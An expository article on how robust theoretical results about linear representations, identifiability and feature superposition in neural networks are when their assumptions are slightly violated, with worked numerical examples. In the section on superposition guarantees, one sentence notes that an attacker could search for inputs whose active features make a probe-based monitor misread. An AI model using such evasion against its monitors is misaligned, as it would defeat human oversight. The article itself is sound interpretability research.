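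Suppose each season in the seasons example has n words, one of which is its name, and all the words for a season behave alike. Every eigenvalue is then n times as large, so the plane of the circle has the eigenvalue 1.4n, the next eigenvalue is n, and the eigenvalue gap is 0.4n. Erasing the entries among the four names is a perturbation of size 1.4, however many other words there are. If the names are the only words, the erasure leaves nothing. With 100 words per season, the eigenvalue gap is 40, and the bound of Yu and colleagues guarantees that the plane turns by less than 6 degrees.

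This guarantee applies only to the 400 words as a whole. The four names make up a hundredth of the vocabulary, so they could move a long way without turning the plane by more than 6 degrees. In this example, though, a direct calculation shows that they stay at the corners of a square, which shrinks by 1 percent. With only one other word per season, the square shrinks by a third. As n grows, the bound falls in proportion to 1/n but each word's share of the eigenvector falls only in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough words the general bound also guarantees that the names keep nearly the same arrangement.

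Karkada and colleagues make the same argument in the limit of very many seasonal words. They also tested the explanation with small vocabularies. After they erased the entries for pairs of months, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The failure with number words shows that the order is lost when the other words don't share the latent variable.

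This protection depends on the model having far fewer dimensions than words, which forces it to rely on the leading eigenvectors. In the idealized case with as many dimensions as words, the inner products reproduce the matrix entry by entry, including the zeros where entries were erased. Another idealization in the derivation is that words are conditionally independent given the time of year. The theorems also cover only word embeddings. The researchers found similar circles in the language model Gemma 2 2B, but they have no proof that its training produces them for the same reason.

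### Recovering sources from a nearly rigid mixture

Other stability theorems concern recovering hidden variables from data. A hidden variable is identifiable if the observations determine it uniquely, up to stated harmless transformations such as a change of order or sign. The standard example is two microphones that each record a mixture of two people's voices. Independent component analysis tries to recover the voices, called the sources, by assuming they are statistically independent. This works for linear mixtures if the sources don't follow a bell curve. If the mixture can be any nonlinear function, the sources are not identifiable.

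Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, consider a case in between. A local isometry is a map that preserves small distances and angles, such as rolling up a sheet of paper without stretching it. Horan, Richardson and Weiss had already proved that independent sources mixed by a local isometry can be recovered exactly, up to order and sign. Their proof first shows that undoing the mixture with any other local isometry leaves at most a rotation or reflection and a shift. Ordinary independent component analysis then finds the right axes.

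Real mixtures stretch distances a little. Buchholz and Schölkopf measure this stretching with Θ. At each point, they take the matrix that describes the map's effect on very small steps and calculate its distance from the nearest rotation. They do the same for the inverse map and combine the distances over all points. For a map that stretches one direction by 10 percent everywhere, the two distances are 0.1 and about 0.09. Θ is zero for a local isometry, once we undo any reflection.

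The first part of the result uses a theorem from the study of elastic materials. If a map from a space to itself is close to some rotation at every point, it is close to a single rotation overall, even though the nearest rotation could have varied from place to place. For example, a sheet kept flat cannot turn by different amounts in different places without stretching. So, of all the representations that reproduce the data, the one closest to a local isometry matches the true sources up to a rotation, a shift and an error of at most a constant times Θ.

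The second part applies independent component analysis to the result. To measure success, Buchholz and Schölkopf match each recovered source with a true one and average the absolute correlations between the matched pairs. For small Θ, this average is at least 1 − CΘ² for another constant C.

A shortfall in correlation proportional to Θ² makes the result look stronger than it is, because it corresponds to an error in the sources proportional to Θ. Suppose a recovered source equals the true one plus an uncorrelated error a tenth as large. Their correlation is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, so a 10 percent error lowers the correlation by only half a percent.

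The theorem shows that recovery becomes perfect as Θ approaches zero. It doesn't show how small Θ has to be, because C depends on the number of sources and their distribution, and no one has worked out its value for realistic data. The proof also assumes that we know the data distribution exactly. Finding the representation closest to a local isometry is also a hard computational problem.

Two further restrictions matter for concepts in language models. The theorem requires sources that vary continuously over a connected range, which excludes a concept with only two values, such as whether a text is in French or English. It also requires exactly independent sources, and Buchholz and Schölkopf say explicitly that they don't consider dependence between them. Their result therefore gives no guarantee for a corpus in which French texts are disproportionately about men. They also show that some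 other identifiability theorems fail under tiny violations.

*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that the sources in a linear mixture remain identifiable if they are only pairwise mean independent, rather than fully independent. Pairwise mean independence means that the value of one source doesn't change the average of another. For example, one speaker could make another's volume more variable without violating this condition. But mean independence still implies zero correlation, so even a correlation of 0.1 violates it. The weaker assumption is useful, but the theorem still requires it to hold exactly.

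### A threshold between exact and approximate recovery

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, allow a violation of conditional independence. In their chest X-ray example, the hidden variable is the state of the patient's lung cancer. Earlier theorems could recover such a variable if separate parts of the image were independent once the disease state was known. But how deeply the patient breathes in affects many parts of the image, and the disease may affect breathing, so the parts remain related even among patients in the same disease state.

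The earlier proofs divide the observations into three blocks. If the blocks are conditionally independent, the observed data determine a matrix (for continuous data, an operator) with one eigenvalue for each hidden state. The eigenvalue is the probability of a particular observation in the second block, given that state. A violation of this independence adds an unknown perturbation to the matrix. If the perturbation has size at most P, each eigenvalue moves by at most κP, where κ is at least 1 and is large when the hidden states are hard to distinguish using the first block.

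Li and colleagues prove that exact recovery still holds if the size of the violation, P, is below a threshold slightly smaller than the minimum distance between two eigenvalues divided by 2κ. Suppose the eigenvalues are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and κ is 1.5. The minimum distance is 0.3, so the threshold is just under 0.1. If the violation is 0.08, each eigenvalue can move by up to 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.12. The first stays between 0.08 and 0.32 and the second between 0.38 and 0.62, so we can still tell them apart. If the violation is 0.12, each can move by up to 0.18, and a value of 0.35 could belong to either the first or the second.

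Above the threshold, exact recovery is no longer guaranteed but may still occur, and a second theorem bounds the error. In the simplest case, where the same κ and P apply to the true and the estimated representation, the error is at most 2κP/c, where c measures how much the data change when the hidden state changes.

Recovery can be exact even when an assumption is false, because it depends on telling separate states apart. A small violation of the assumption doesn't change the result as long as the states remain distinguishable. The angle between two directions changes continuously, so we shouldn't expect a claim of orthogonality to hold exactly under a similar violation.

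The threshold also usually doesn't help when the hidden variable varies continuously, as the size of a tumour does. The eigenvalues then usually vary continuously too, so the smallest distance between them is zero. In that case no violation is small enough for the exact guarantee, and only the approximate theorem is useful.

"Exact" here also means only that the recovered variable is an invertible function of the true one, which leaves angles and directions undetermined. To recover the separate components of the hidden variable, Li and colleagues assume that the components are independent, or that a known additional variable accounts for their dependence. They also require each component to leave a distinctive pattern in the observations.

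In their experiments with artificial data, their method recovered the hidden variables better than several alternatives on both sides of the threshold. One alternative, which assumed conditional independence, did much worse in the test of exact recovery. But the researchers used a different dataset for each side, so the experiments don't measure how recovery declines as the violation grows.

### Reaching the conclusion from different assumptions

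A conclusion can also be robust because it follows from more than one assumption, as with Levins's three models of niche breadth. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive linear representations in two ways. In their model, every word corresponds to a combination of binary concepts. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some concepts (royal) and leaves others open (male or female). The network has a vector f for each context and a vector g for each word, and the probability of a word is proportional to the exponential of their inner product. The logarithm of the odds of "king" against "queen" is therefore

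f(context) · [g(king) − g(queen)].

The first derivation assumes that, in every context that leaves gender open, the model gives "king" against "queen" the same log-odds as "man" against "woman". The step from "queen" to "king" then has the same inner product with each of those context vectors as the step from "woman" to "man", so the two steps can differ only in parts orthogonal to all of those vectors. The assumption holds if gender and royalty are independent, because the odds of male against female then don't depend on whether someone is royal.

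By the same algebra, if the log-odds differ by 0.05 in some context, the difference between the two steps has an inner product of 0.05 with that context's vector. The steps then differ by 0.05 in the vector's direction if the vector has length 1, but by 0.5 if it has length 0.1. As with the eigenvalue gap, the damage depends on the size of the violation relative to another quantity, which here is how strongly the contexts vary in the affected direction.

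Jiang and colleagues' second derivation doesn't need the odds to match, which they often don't in ordinary text. It concerns contexts that determine the concept, so that one of the two words should have a probability of zero. The network can approach zero only by making the inner products ever larger. As gradient descent continues, the vectors keep growing, but the directions of the steps approach the direction that separates the two kinds of context with the widest gap. This follows from the same known result that Uselis and colleagues use in their proof. Every pair of words that differs only in gender has the same two kinds of context, so all the steps end up parallel.

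Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem, in which the contexts determine only one concept. One theorem assumes the context vectors are fixed. Another assumes that the context and word vectors are both trained, and that they start out orthogonal and equal in length. In that case, the differences between context vectors also align with the differences between word vectors.

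The second derivation allows concepts to depend on each other, but it makes its own idealized assumption, that a context can give the wrong word a probability of exactly zero. If the wrong word were instead a million times less likely than the right one, log-odds of 13.8 would be enough to match that ratio. The vectors could then stop growing, and the proof's argument about unlimited training would no longer strictly apply. Linear structure might still appear, since training could move the steps close to a common direction long before the log-odds reached 13.8.

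Simulations by Jiang and colleagues support this. They generated data from random networks of three to seven concepts, many of them dependent on one another, and trained models on it. The steps for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more, where 1 means exactly parallel. The dependence between concepts was random and could be substantial, so the linear structure doesn't seem to require even approximately matching odds. In the language model LLaMA-2, the steps between contexts lined up better with the steps between words when the concepts matched, but much less closely than in the simulations.

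Jiang and colleagues also prove that unrelated concepts have orthogonal steps under certain conditions, including that the steps between contexts are parallel to the steps between words. In the simulations, however, models with enough dimensions had nearly orthogonal steps for different concepts whether or not the concepts were related. Near-orthogonal directions in such a model are therefore poor evidence that the concepts are independent. The number of dimensions may be decisive, given the clustering that Prieto and colleagues saw under strong compression.

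## Proofs that a small violation can overturn a conclusion

Some theorems have no useful bound of this kind. The geometry can be completely different when a single example is misplaced or when two models' predictions barely differ.

### One example on the wrong side

The proofs in Uselis et al. and Jiang et al. use the fact that gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest gap. Four examples are enough to show how much this tendency depends on exact separation.

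Suppose the positive examples are at (1, 0) and (1, 4), and the negative ones are at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The vertical axis separates them with a gap of 2, the widest possible. The widest-gap direction is perpendicular to this axis, so it is (1, 0).

Logistic regression gives each example x a score s = w·x and converts it into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s) that the example is positive. If w classifies every example correctly, doubling it makes every prediction more confident and reduces the loss, so no finite w is best. Gradient descent keeps making w longer, and only its direction can converge. With w = (5, 1), a positive example at (1, 0) scores 5 and one at (1, 4) scores 9. Each contributes roughly e^−s to the loss, so the first, which is nearer the boundary, contributes about 55 times as much as the second. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary increasingly determine its direction.

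Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that w approaches the widest-gap direction for every linearly separable dataset. For almost all datasets, the error in the direction shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The result is specific to gradient descent, and adaptive methods such as Adam or a fixed penalty on large weights can lead to a different direction.

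The table shows the effect of adding one more positive example. As in the theorem, the boundary has to pass through the origin.

| Added positive example | Still separable? | Where gradient descent leads | Turn from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Direction (1, 0) | 0° |
| (−0.5, 3) | Yes | Direction (2, 1) | 26.6° |
| (−1, 0) | No | Direction (0, 1) | 90° |
| (−2, −2) | No | The point (−0.03, 0.41) | 95° |

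Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, explain the last two rows by dividing any dataset into two parts. An example belongs to the separable part if some direction classifies it correctly without misclassifying any other example. The remaining examples conflict, because any direction that classifies one of them correctly misclassifies another. Gradient descent converges to a unique finite optimum for the conflicting examples. Meanwhile, w grows without limit at right angles to those examples, along the widest-gap direction of the separable part.

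The positive example at (−1, 0) is at the same point as a negative one, much as "Table" can appear in a dataset once as English and once as French. The three examples on the horizontal axis therefore conflict, and the horizontal part of w stops growing at 0.69. The vertical part keeps growing because it still separates (1, 4) from (−1, −4), so w ends up pointing almost straight up. If the positive example is at (−2, −2) instead, all five examples conflict and both parts of w stop growing.

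Inseparable data don't always have this effect. Ji and Telgarsky also describe two circles of points, one for each class, that touch at the origin. The point where they touch makes exact separation impossible, but gradient descent still approaches the direction that separates all the other points by the widest gap.

One example in five is not a small violation, so suppose we replace each of the original four points with 25 identical examples. With the stray example at (−2, −2), the optimum moves to (3.48, 0.28), only 4.6 degrees from (1, 0). With the stray example at (−0.5, 3), the eventual turn is still 26.6 degrees. It would be the same with a million copies of each point, because the widest gap depends only on where the nearest points are. The share of examples on the wrong side is therefore a poor measure of how far the data are from satisfying the theorem.

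Researchers often fit probes with a penalty on large weights. With the penalty, the optimum is always finite and one example among millions can barely move it, but the exact widest-gap result no longer holds.

### Nearly identical predictions from different geometries

Other theorems concern how far a model's predictions determine its representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study models of the form that Jiang and colleagues used. In these models, the probability of an output is proportional to exp(f·g), where f is the input's vector and g is the output's. The last layer of most language models and many image classifiers has this form.

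According to a known theorem, if two such models give every output the same probability for every input, and the vectors of one model span the whole space, then the input vectors of the two models differ only by an invertible linear transformation. The proof uses the difference between each output's log-probability and that of a reference output. This difference equals f·[g(output) − g(reference)], so each comparison gives one linear equation for the input vector f. In a space of M dimensions, M suitable comparisons determine f. Since the two models agree on all the log-probabilities, a single matrix converts the input vectors of one into those of the other. Any concept that a linear probe can read from one model is therefore also linearly readable in the other.

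Two separately trained models never agree exactly. The usual measure of the difference between their predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities p₁, p₂, … from one model and q₁, q₂, … from the other, it is

KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … ,

averaged over the inputs. It is zero only if the predictions are identical. It is also closely related to training, because a model that minimizes the standard loss on data generated by p also minimizes its KL divergence from p.

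KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so improbable outputs contribute little to it. Suppose one model gives three words the probabilities 0.9989, 0.001 and 0.0001, and another model swaps the last two. The KL divergence is about 0.002, although the second word is ten times as likely as the third in the first model and a tenth as likely in the other. If the two small probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the KL divergence would be about 0.000002, but these ratios would not change.

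Nielsen and colleagues use this to construct pairs of models with almost the same predictions and very different representations. We can build a small pair of this kind with four labels in a plane. In the first model, the vectors for "cat", "dog", "car" and "ship" point right, up, left and down. In the second, "dog" and "car" swap directions. In both models, the label vectors have length ρ, and each image's vector has length 1 and points the same way as its label's vector.

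The KL divergence between the models falls from 0.13 at ρ = 3 to 0.015 at ρ = 6 and 0.00007 at ρ = 12, because both models come to give the right label a probability of almost 1. The image vectors do not change with ρ. In the first model, a diagonal line separates the animals from the vehicles. In the second, the animals are at the left and right and the vehicles are at the top and bottom, so no straight line can separate them. The concept "animal" is therefore linearly represented only in the first model, however close the two models' predictions become.

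By the general theorem, such pairs exist for any KL divergence above zero if there are more labels than dimensions. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations, which is 1 if each is a linear transformation of the other, never exceeded 0.001.

They found a similar rearrangement in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one training run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two models had almost the same loss on new photographs (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, which shows that equally good models can have different geometries. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions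 were not close, and the pair isn't an example of the theorem. The models also had only two dimensions for ten classes, far fewer than researchers normally use.

### A distance that does control the geometry

The conclusion is stable if we measure the difference between predictions differently. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares the models' log-probabilities after adjusting for how much they vary, so improbable labels count as much as probable ones. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the models' M-dimensional representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε.

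This guarantee is very weak in practice. In two dimensions it is informative only if ε is below 0.25, but the distance between the two CIFAR-10 models was about 1.55. In 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.00012.

A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. A logit is the inner product f·g before the model converts it into a probability. The logit distance adds up the squared differences between two models' logits for each input, averages the sums over all inputs and takes the square root. For the four-label models, it rises from 4.2 to 17 as ρ goes from 3 to 12, even though the KL divergence falls almost to zero. A small logit distance guarantees similar representations, but the guarantee weakens if the logits hardly vary in some direction, much as a small eigenvalue gap weakens the Davis–Kahan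 bound.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance if no probability is below some minimum τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. If τ is one in a million, this bound guarantees a logit distance of 1 or less only when the KL divergence is below about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. A better proof wouldn't relax this requirement much, because the bound's dependence on τ is already nearly the best possible.

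Nielsen and colleagues tested whether this matters when one network learns to imitate another. They trained "teacher" networks to recognize 33 classes of bird in synthetic images, along with 33 attributes such as the colour of the crest. "Student" networks then learned from the teachers' predictions about the class alone:

| Network | Accuracy on class | Accuracy of linear probes on attributes |
|---|---|---|
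| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained to minimize KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Student trained to minimize squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.03 on the attributes, so the students trained on KL divergence had lost almost all the linearly readable information about them, even though they classified the birds as well as their teachers did.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a small KL divergence, because the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from their teachers than the students trained to minimize it. Some of the loss may therefore reflect poor training rather than the gap between the two distances. The researchers have not yet repeated the test on language models. Matching logits also has a drawback: a teacher's logits for very unlikely labels may be mostly noise, which the student then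 copies.

These theorems prove that dissimilar pairs exist, not that training usually produces them. In the earlier paper, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks trained on an artificial task learned more similar predictions and representations. Other researchers have found linear similarity between models trained with the standard loss. Something about training may therefore lead models to a common geometry, but the theorem about identical predictions doesn't explain what. That theorem also covers only the last layer, so it guarantees nothing about the middle layers that interpretability researchers often study.

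### Assumptions that everything nearly satisfies

Saying that a system nearly satisfies an assumption is informative only if some systems are far from satisfying it. Buchholz and Schölkopf point out that several identifiability theorems rely on assumptions that every system nearly satisfies.

To recover two voices from two recordings, we can assume that the mixture is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces. Other researchers have proved that this assumption makes certain kinds of sources identifiable up to a linear transformation. But piecewise linear functions are dense in the continuous functions, which means that with enough flat pieces they can follow any continuous function as closely as we like, just as a polygon with enough sides can follow a circle. Every continuous mixture is therefore nearly piecewise linear, including those for which recovery is impossible.

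Even if the assumption is exactly true, a finite number of recordings may not support the conclusion. Suppose the true mixture is piecewise linear, as the theorem assumes. Some false mixture that isn't piecewise linear would produce the same recordings from quite different sources. Some piecewise linear mixtures are extremely close to the false one, so they produce almost the same recordings as the true one. The theorem guarantees that perfect knowledge of the distribution of recordings would rule them out, but with a finite number of recordings, some are always too close to the false mixture to rule out. The same argument applies to mixtures described by polynomials of any degree.

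Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate this with sources that follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Their mixture rotates each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, like stirring a cup of coffee. This moves the points but leaves their distribution unchanged, because the bell curve is the same in every direction. They used a piecewise linear approximation of this mixture, so in theory the data determine it up to a linear transformation.

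They then trained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network maps the data to hidden variables and a decoder network maps them back. They started it at the correct answer, with the true mixture as the decoder and its inverse as the encoder, but training moved it to a simple rotation or reflection of the data. The evidence for the true mixture was too weak to overcome the autoencoder's tendency to learn simple functions.

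This is only one toy example, but it suggests that when a network trained on real data recovers the expected variables, the reason may be the network's bias toward simple functions rather than a theorem of this type. In that case, recovery could fail for variables that combine in a complicated way.

Local isometries, which preserve small distances, don't have this problem. A map that doubles all distances is not close to any local isometry, which is why Buchholz and Schölkopf could prove that recovery degrades gradually as a mixture moves away from being one. Independence doesn't have this problem either. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.5 in a corpus, its distribution can't be close to one in which they are independent.

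### Readable features at unexpected angles

The "cat" and "happy" example showed that linear probes can read features accurately when the concept directions are not orthogonal. Garg and colleagues prove that this is possible even when the directions are almost parallel.

The construction starts with a large set of nearly orthogonal unit vectors, one for each feature, and two spare vectors, u and v, that are nearly orthogonal to all of them and to each other. A feature with vector c has the concept direction c + λu and the probe vector c + λv. Since u and v are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the feature vectors, adding them has almost no effect on the inner product of a probe with a concept direction, and each probe still gives about 1 for its own feature and about 0 for the others.

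The angles, however, change greatly. With λ = 3, the cosine between a feature's own concept direction and its probe is about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. The cosine between the concept directions of two different features is about 0.9, an angle of 26 degrees. Someone who measured these angles might wrongly conclude that the features were nearly identical and that the probes were almost unrelated to them.

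This is possible because the vectors are long. Garg and colleagues prove that if no concept direction or probe is longer than 1 and the errors approach zero, each probe must align with its own concept direction, and different concept directions must become orthogonal.

A small departure from unit length permits a much larger departure from orthogonality. For perfect probes, let L be the length of a concept direction times the length of its probe. The cosine between that direction and any other concept direction is then at most √(1 − 1/L²) in size. For the "cat" direction in the first example, the lengths are 1 and 1.25, so the limit is 0.6, which is exactly the cosine between "cat" and "happy". The limit rises continuously from 0 when both lengths are 1 to about 0.2 when both are 1 percent above 1, and to 0.56 when both are 10 percent above 1.

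A researcher can check L directly for a trained probe, as long as the concept direction and the probe use the same scale for the feature's strength. A value close to 1 supports the theorem's interpretation of the angle between concept directions, but if L is large, accurate probes provide little information about that angle.

### Small overlaps that add up

Even when the concept directions are all nearly orthogonal, their combined effect can be large. Suppose all the directions have length 1, and a researcher uses a target feature's own direction as its probe. A text activates 100 other features with strength 1, and each of their directions has a cosine of either 0.02 or −0.02 with the target's direction. Each active feature then changes the probe's reading by 0.02 in one direction or the other, so together they can shift it by as much as 2.

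If all 100 contributions have the same sign, the total interference is 100 × 0.02 = 2 in magnitude, and a target feature with strength 1 would read as 3 or −1. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel and the interference is typically about √100 × 0.02 = 0.2, so the reading falls between 0.8 and 1.2 about two-thirds of the time. Every pair of directions is equally close to orthogonal in both cases, so we could not distinguish them using a table of absolute pairwise cosines.

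Garg and colleagues' bound covers the worst case. Their construction keeps the total error below ε for every possible set of k active features by keeping each cosine below ε/k. Nearly orthogonal directions become scarce as the permitted cosine shrinks, so the number of dimensions has to grow roughly with k². They prove that no other choice of directions and linear probes can do much better.

Typical cases need far fewer dimensions. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, assumes that the directions are random and independent of one another, and that the set of active features doesn't depend on them. Without other noise, the errors for all m features then stay below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of dimensions is at least about

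(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The number of dimensions needed in Vompa's formula grows with k, the number of active features, rather than with k². With 100,000 features, 4,096 dimensions, a failure probability of 1 percent and an error limit of 0.5, the formula allows about 30 active features. That error limit is enough to tell a feature with strength 1 from an inactive one. Under the same limits, the random construction of Garg and colleagues guarantees success for every possible combination of at most 4 active features.

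The two results guarantee different things. Under Vompa's, a given set of 30 features will probably be readable, but some of the enormous number of possible sets will fail. That may be acceptable for a researcher who describes ordinary texts. It is less reassuring for a monitor that has to withstand deliberate attacks, because an attacker can search for inputs that produce the sets that fail.

Vompa tested the predicted failure rates with 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings. A refined version of the formula matched the observed rates closely when failures were rare. But the simulations, like the formula, assumed random directions and randomly chosen active features, so this tested the calculation but not those assumptions. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

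Real features are unlikely to meet these assumptions exactly. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, related words had similar directions, so their contributions tended to have the same sign. This could make a probe for "December" misread a text about Christmas in July. Even if each of the 100 features in the example has only a 60 percent chance of adding to the target rather than subtracting from it, the average interference is 0.4, twice the typical amount with random signs. Researchers therefore need to add up the interference from features that real texts activate together to find out whether overlaps are harmless in a particular model.

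## Experiments that break an assumption by a known amount

When no theorem limits the effect of violating an assumption, researchers can measure that effect. They write a program that generates data with a known structure, so they know which assumption fails and by how much. They train a network on the data, compare its activations with the predicted geometry, and repeat the experiment with a larger violation. They also do a run with no violation as a check, because the predicted geometry should appear there if the theory and the measurements are sound.

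Such an experiment can support the stability premise, but only for the kind of network and the kind of violation that the researchers tried.

### Five hidden processes behind one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues study sequences that several hidden processes produce together. A simple hidden process moves at random between a few states and emits a symbol at each step. To predict its future, an observer needs only the probability of each state, given the symbols so far.

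Suppose there are two processes, each either on or off. The first is on with probability p and the second with probability q. A joint representation contains a probability for each of the four combinations of states. These four probabilities add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A factored representation has p along one direction and q along an orthogonal direction, so it needs only two dimensions.

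If the two processes are independent given the tokens so far, the four probabilities are pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding the first two gives p, and adding the first and third gives q. A linear map therefore turns the joint representation into the factored one without losing information, because p and q determine all four probabilities.

Shai and colleagues prove this for any number of processes, provided that each token updates the probabilities for each process separately. Under this condition, probabilities that start out as products remain products after every token. The processes may still influence one another through the symbols they emit, since the token reveals those symbols.

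Factoring reduces the number of dimensions needed, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of processes. The experiments used five processes, and the probabilities for each varied in two dimensions. A factored representation therefore needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint one needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The theorem shows only that a network can use ten dimensions without predicting any worse. A joint representation predicts equally well, so only an experiment can show which representation training produces.

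At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. The researchers gave each of the 432 possible combinations its own token, and nothing about a token indicated which five symbols it stood for. They trained small transformers to predict the next token. The main network had four layers and 120-dimensional activations and took sequences of eight tokens.

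Shai and colleagues counted the dimensions in use as the number of principal components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance in the activations. This number was about 100 before training, fell below 10 early in training, and then settled at 11. By the same measure, a joint representation would need 135 dimensions, more than the main network had, so that network could not have held a full joint representation even if training had favoured one. The more informative result comes from networks with 480 dimensions, which had plenty of room for a joint representation and still used the factored form.

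Linear probes recovered the state probabilities of all five processes. Accurate probes don't show that the directions are orthogonal, so the researchers also measured each process's subspace. They varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and found the principal components of the resulting activations. The five subspaces needed 14 dimensions in total when measured one at a time and 12 when measured together, so they shared few directions.

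Equal totals don't establish orthogonality, though Shai and colleagues treat them as a sign of it. Two lines 37 degrees apart also need one dimension each and two together. Their other measure is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which runs from 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal to 1 when one contains the other. During training, this overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the first two principal components of each. This matches the prediction, because the theory gives each process exactly two dimensions and the remaining components carried little variance. The overlap was substantial before training, and its fall is more informative than its low final value, because two random planes in 120 dimensions would also barely overlap.

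The separation begins in the table that assigns a vector to each token. After training, this table had about 12 important dimensions, the number needed to describe the five symbols separately (two for each set of three symbols and three for each set of four). The table had no such structure before training.

In another experiment, the processes formed a chain, and the behaviour of each depended on symbols emitted by those further up. This made the processes correlated but preserved conditional independence, which the theorem assumes. The activations again settled at about 10 dimensions, which suggests that full independence isn't needed.

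### Adding noise to the tokens

To break the condition, Shai and colleagues gave each token a probability ε of being replaced by a random one. This makes the tokens less reliable and also links the processes, because a random token is misleading about all of them at once.

Suppose there are two hidden switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and the token reports both positions. With ε = 0.2, a fifth of the tokens are random choices among the four possible reports. After the report "up, up", the probability that both switches are up is 0.85, and each of the other three combinations has a probability of 0.05. Each switch on its own is up with probability 0.9, but if we learn that the first is down, the token must have been random, so the probability that the second is up drops to 0.5.

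A factored representation contains only the two values of 0.9, so it loses the correlation between the switches. It implies that both are up with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the true probability is 0.85. With ε = 0.02 the gap is smaller, since the true probability is 0.985 and the product is 0.980.

Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight noise levels from 0 to 50 percent. At every level they report, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, then gradually gained dimensions later in training. With up to 5 percent noise, the spread of variance across dimensions differed only slightly from the noise-free case. From 10 percent upwards, the networks needed more and more dimensions. Even when half the tokens were random, the result was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

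For this kind of violation, the low-dimensional structure degrades gradually. The early collapse is harder to interpret. Shai and colleagues regard it as evidence that transformers are biased toward factored representations, since the networks adopt one even though a joint representation would predict better. But tracking each process separately may just be the fastest way to reduce error at first, while learning the links between processes takes longer and reduces error less. The number of dimensions would change in much the same way under either explanation.

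For the noisy runs, the researchers report the number of dimensions but not the angles between subspaces, so a ten-dimensional representation could still have subspaces that are not orthogonal. The noise also affects all five processes alike, and a lasting dependence between two particular processes might have a different effect.

The close match to ten dimensions also depends partly on the type of network. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, used close to ten dimensions when they had 32 available, but about 16 when they had 64. A variant called the LSTM spread its activations across more dimensions even when it had 32. All of these networks were still much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

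These results concern small networks trained on artificial sequences. Shai and colleagues think it plausible that large language models factor their representations too, and argue that the pressure to do so must be extreme because these models must represent so much in a limited number of dimensions. The conjecture is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and it requires ordinary text to come from processes that are close to conditionally independent.

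### Correlated words and the shapes they produce

Prieto and colleagues question the standard account of superposition, which assumes that features are uncorrelated and rarely active, and therefore treats interference as random error. A network can reduce this error by spreading the feature directions apart, and by subtracting a small amount from each reading and then replacing negative results with zero (a ReLU). The account predicts that the directions form regular shapes, such as opposite pairs or the corners of a regular polytope (a polygon's counterpart in any number of dimensions).

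To get realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common words such as prepositions. They recorded which of these words occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, which gave about 1.6 million lists of ones and zeros for training. A small network compresses each list to m numbers by adding up the directions of the words present, then reconstructs the list. The features are the words, so the researchers know what the network should recover.

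For a word i with direction wᵢ, the reconstruction is

ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ),

where f is 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the sum runs over all the other words j, and bᵢ is an adjustable offset. The sum is the interference.

If two words always occur together, a network can give them the same direction, with length 1/√2. When both are present, each word contributes 0.5 to its own reconstruction and 0.5 to the other's through interference, so both come out at exactly 1. The pair takes up one dimension instead of two, and its squared weights add up to 1 instead of 2. But if one of the words ever occurs alone, both come out at 0.5. A negative offset can suppress the false reading, but it also weakens the true one.

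This arithmetic explains why the size of the bottleneck, m, and weight decay matter. Weight decay is a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is about d if the network represents d features with separate directions of about length 1, but it can be as low as m if the network uses the correlations. Weight decay therefore favours shared directions, and a small bottleneck makes them hard to avoid.

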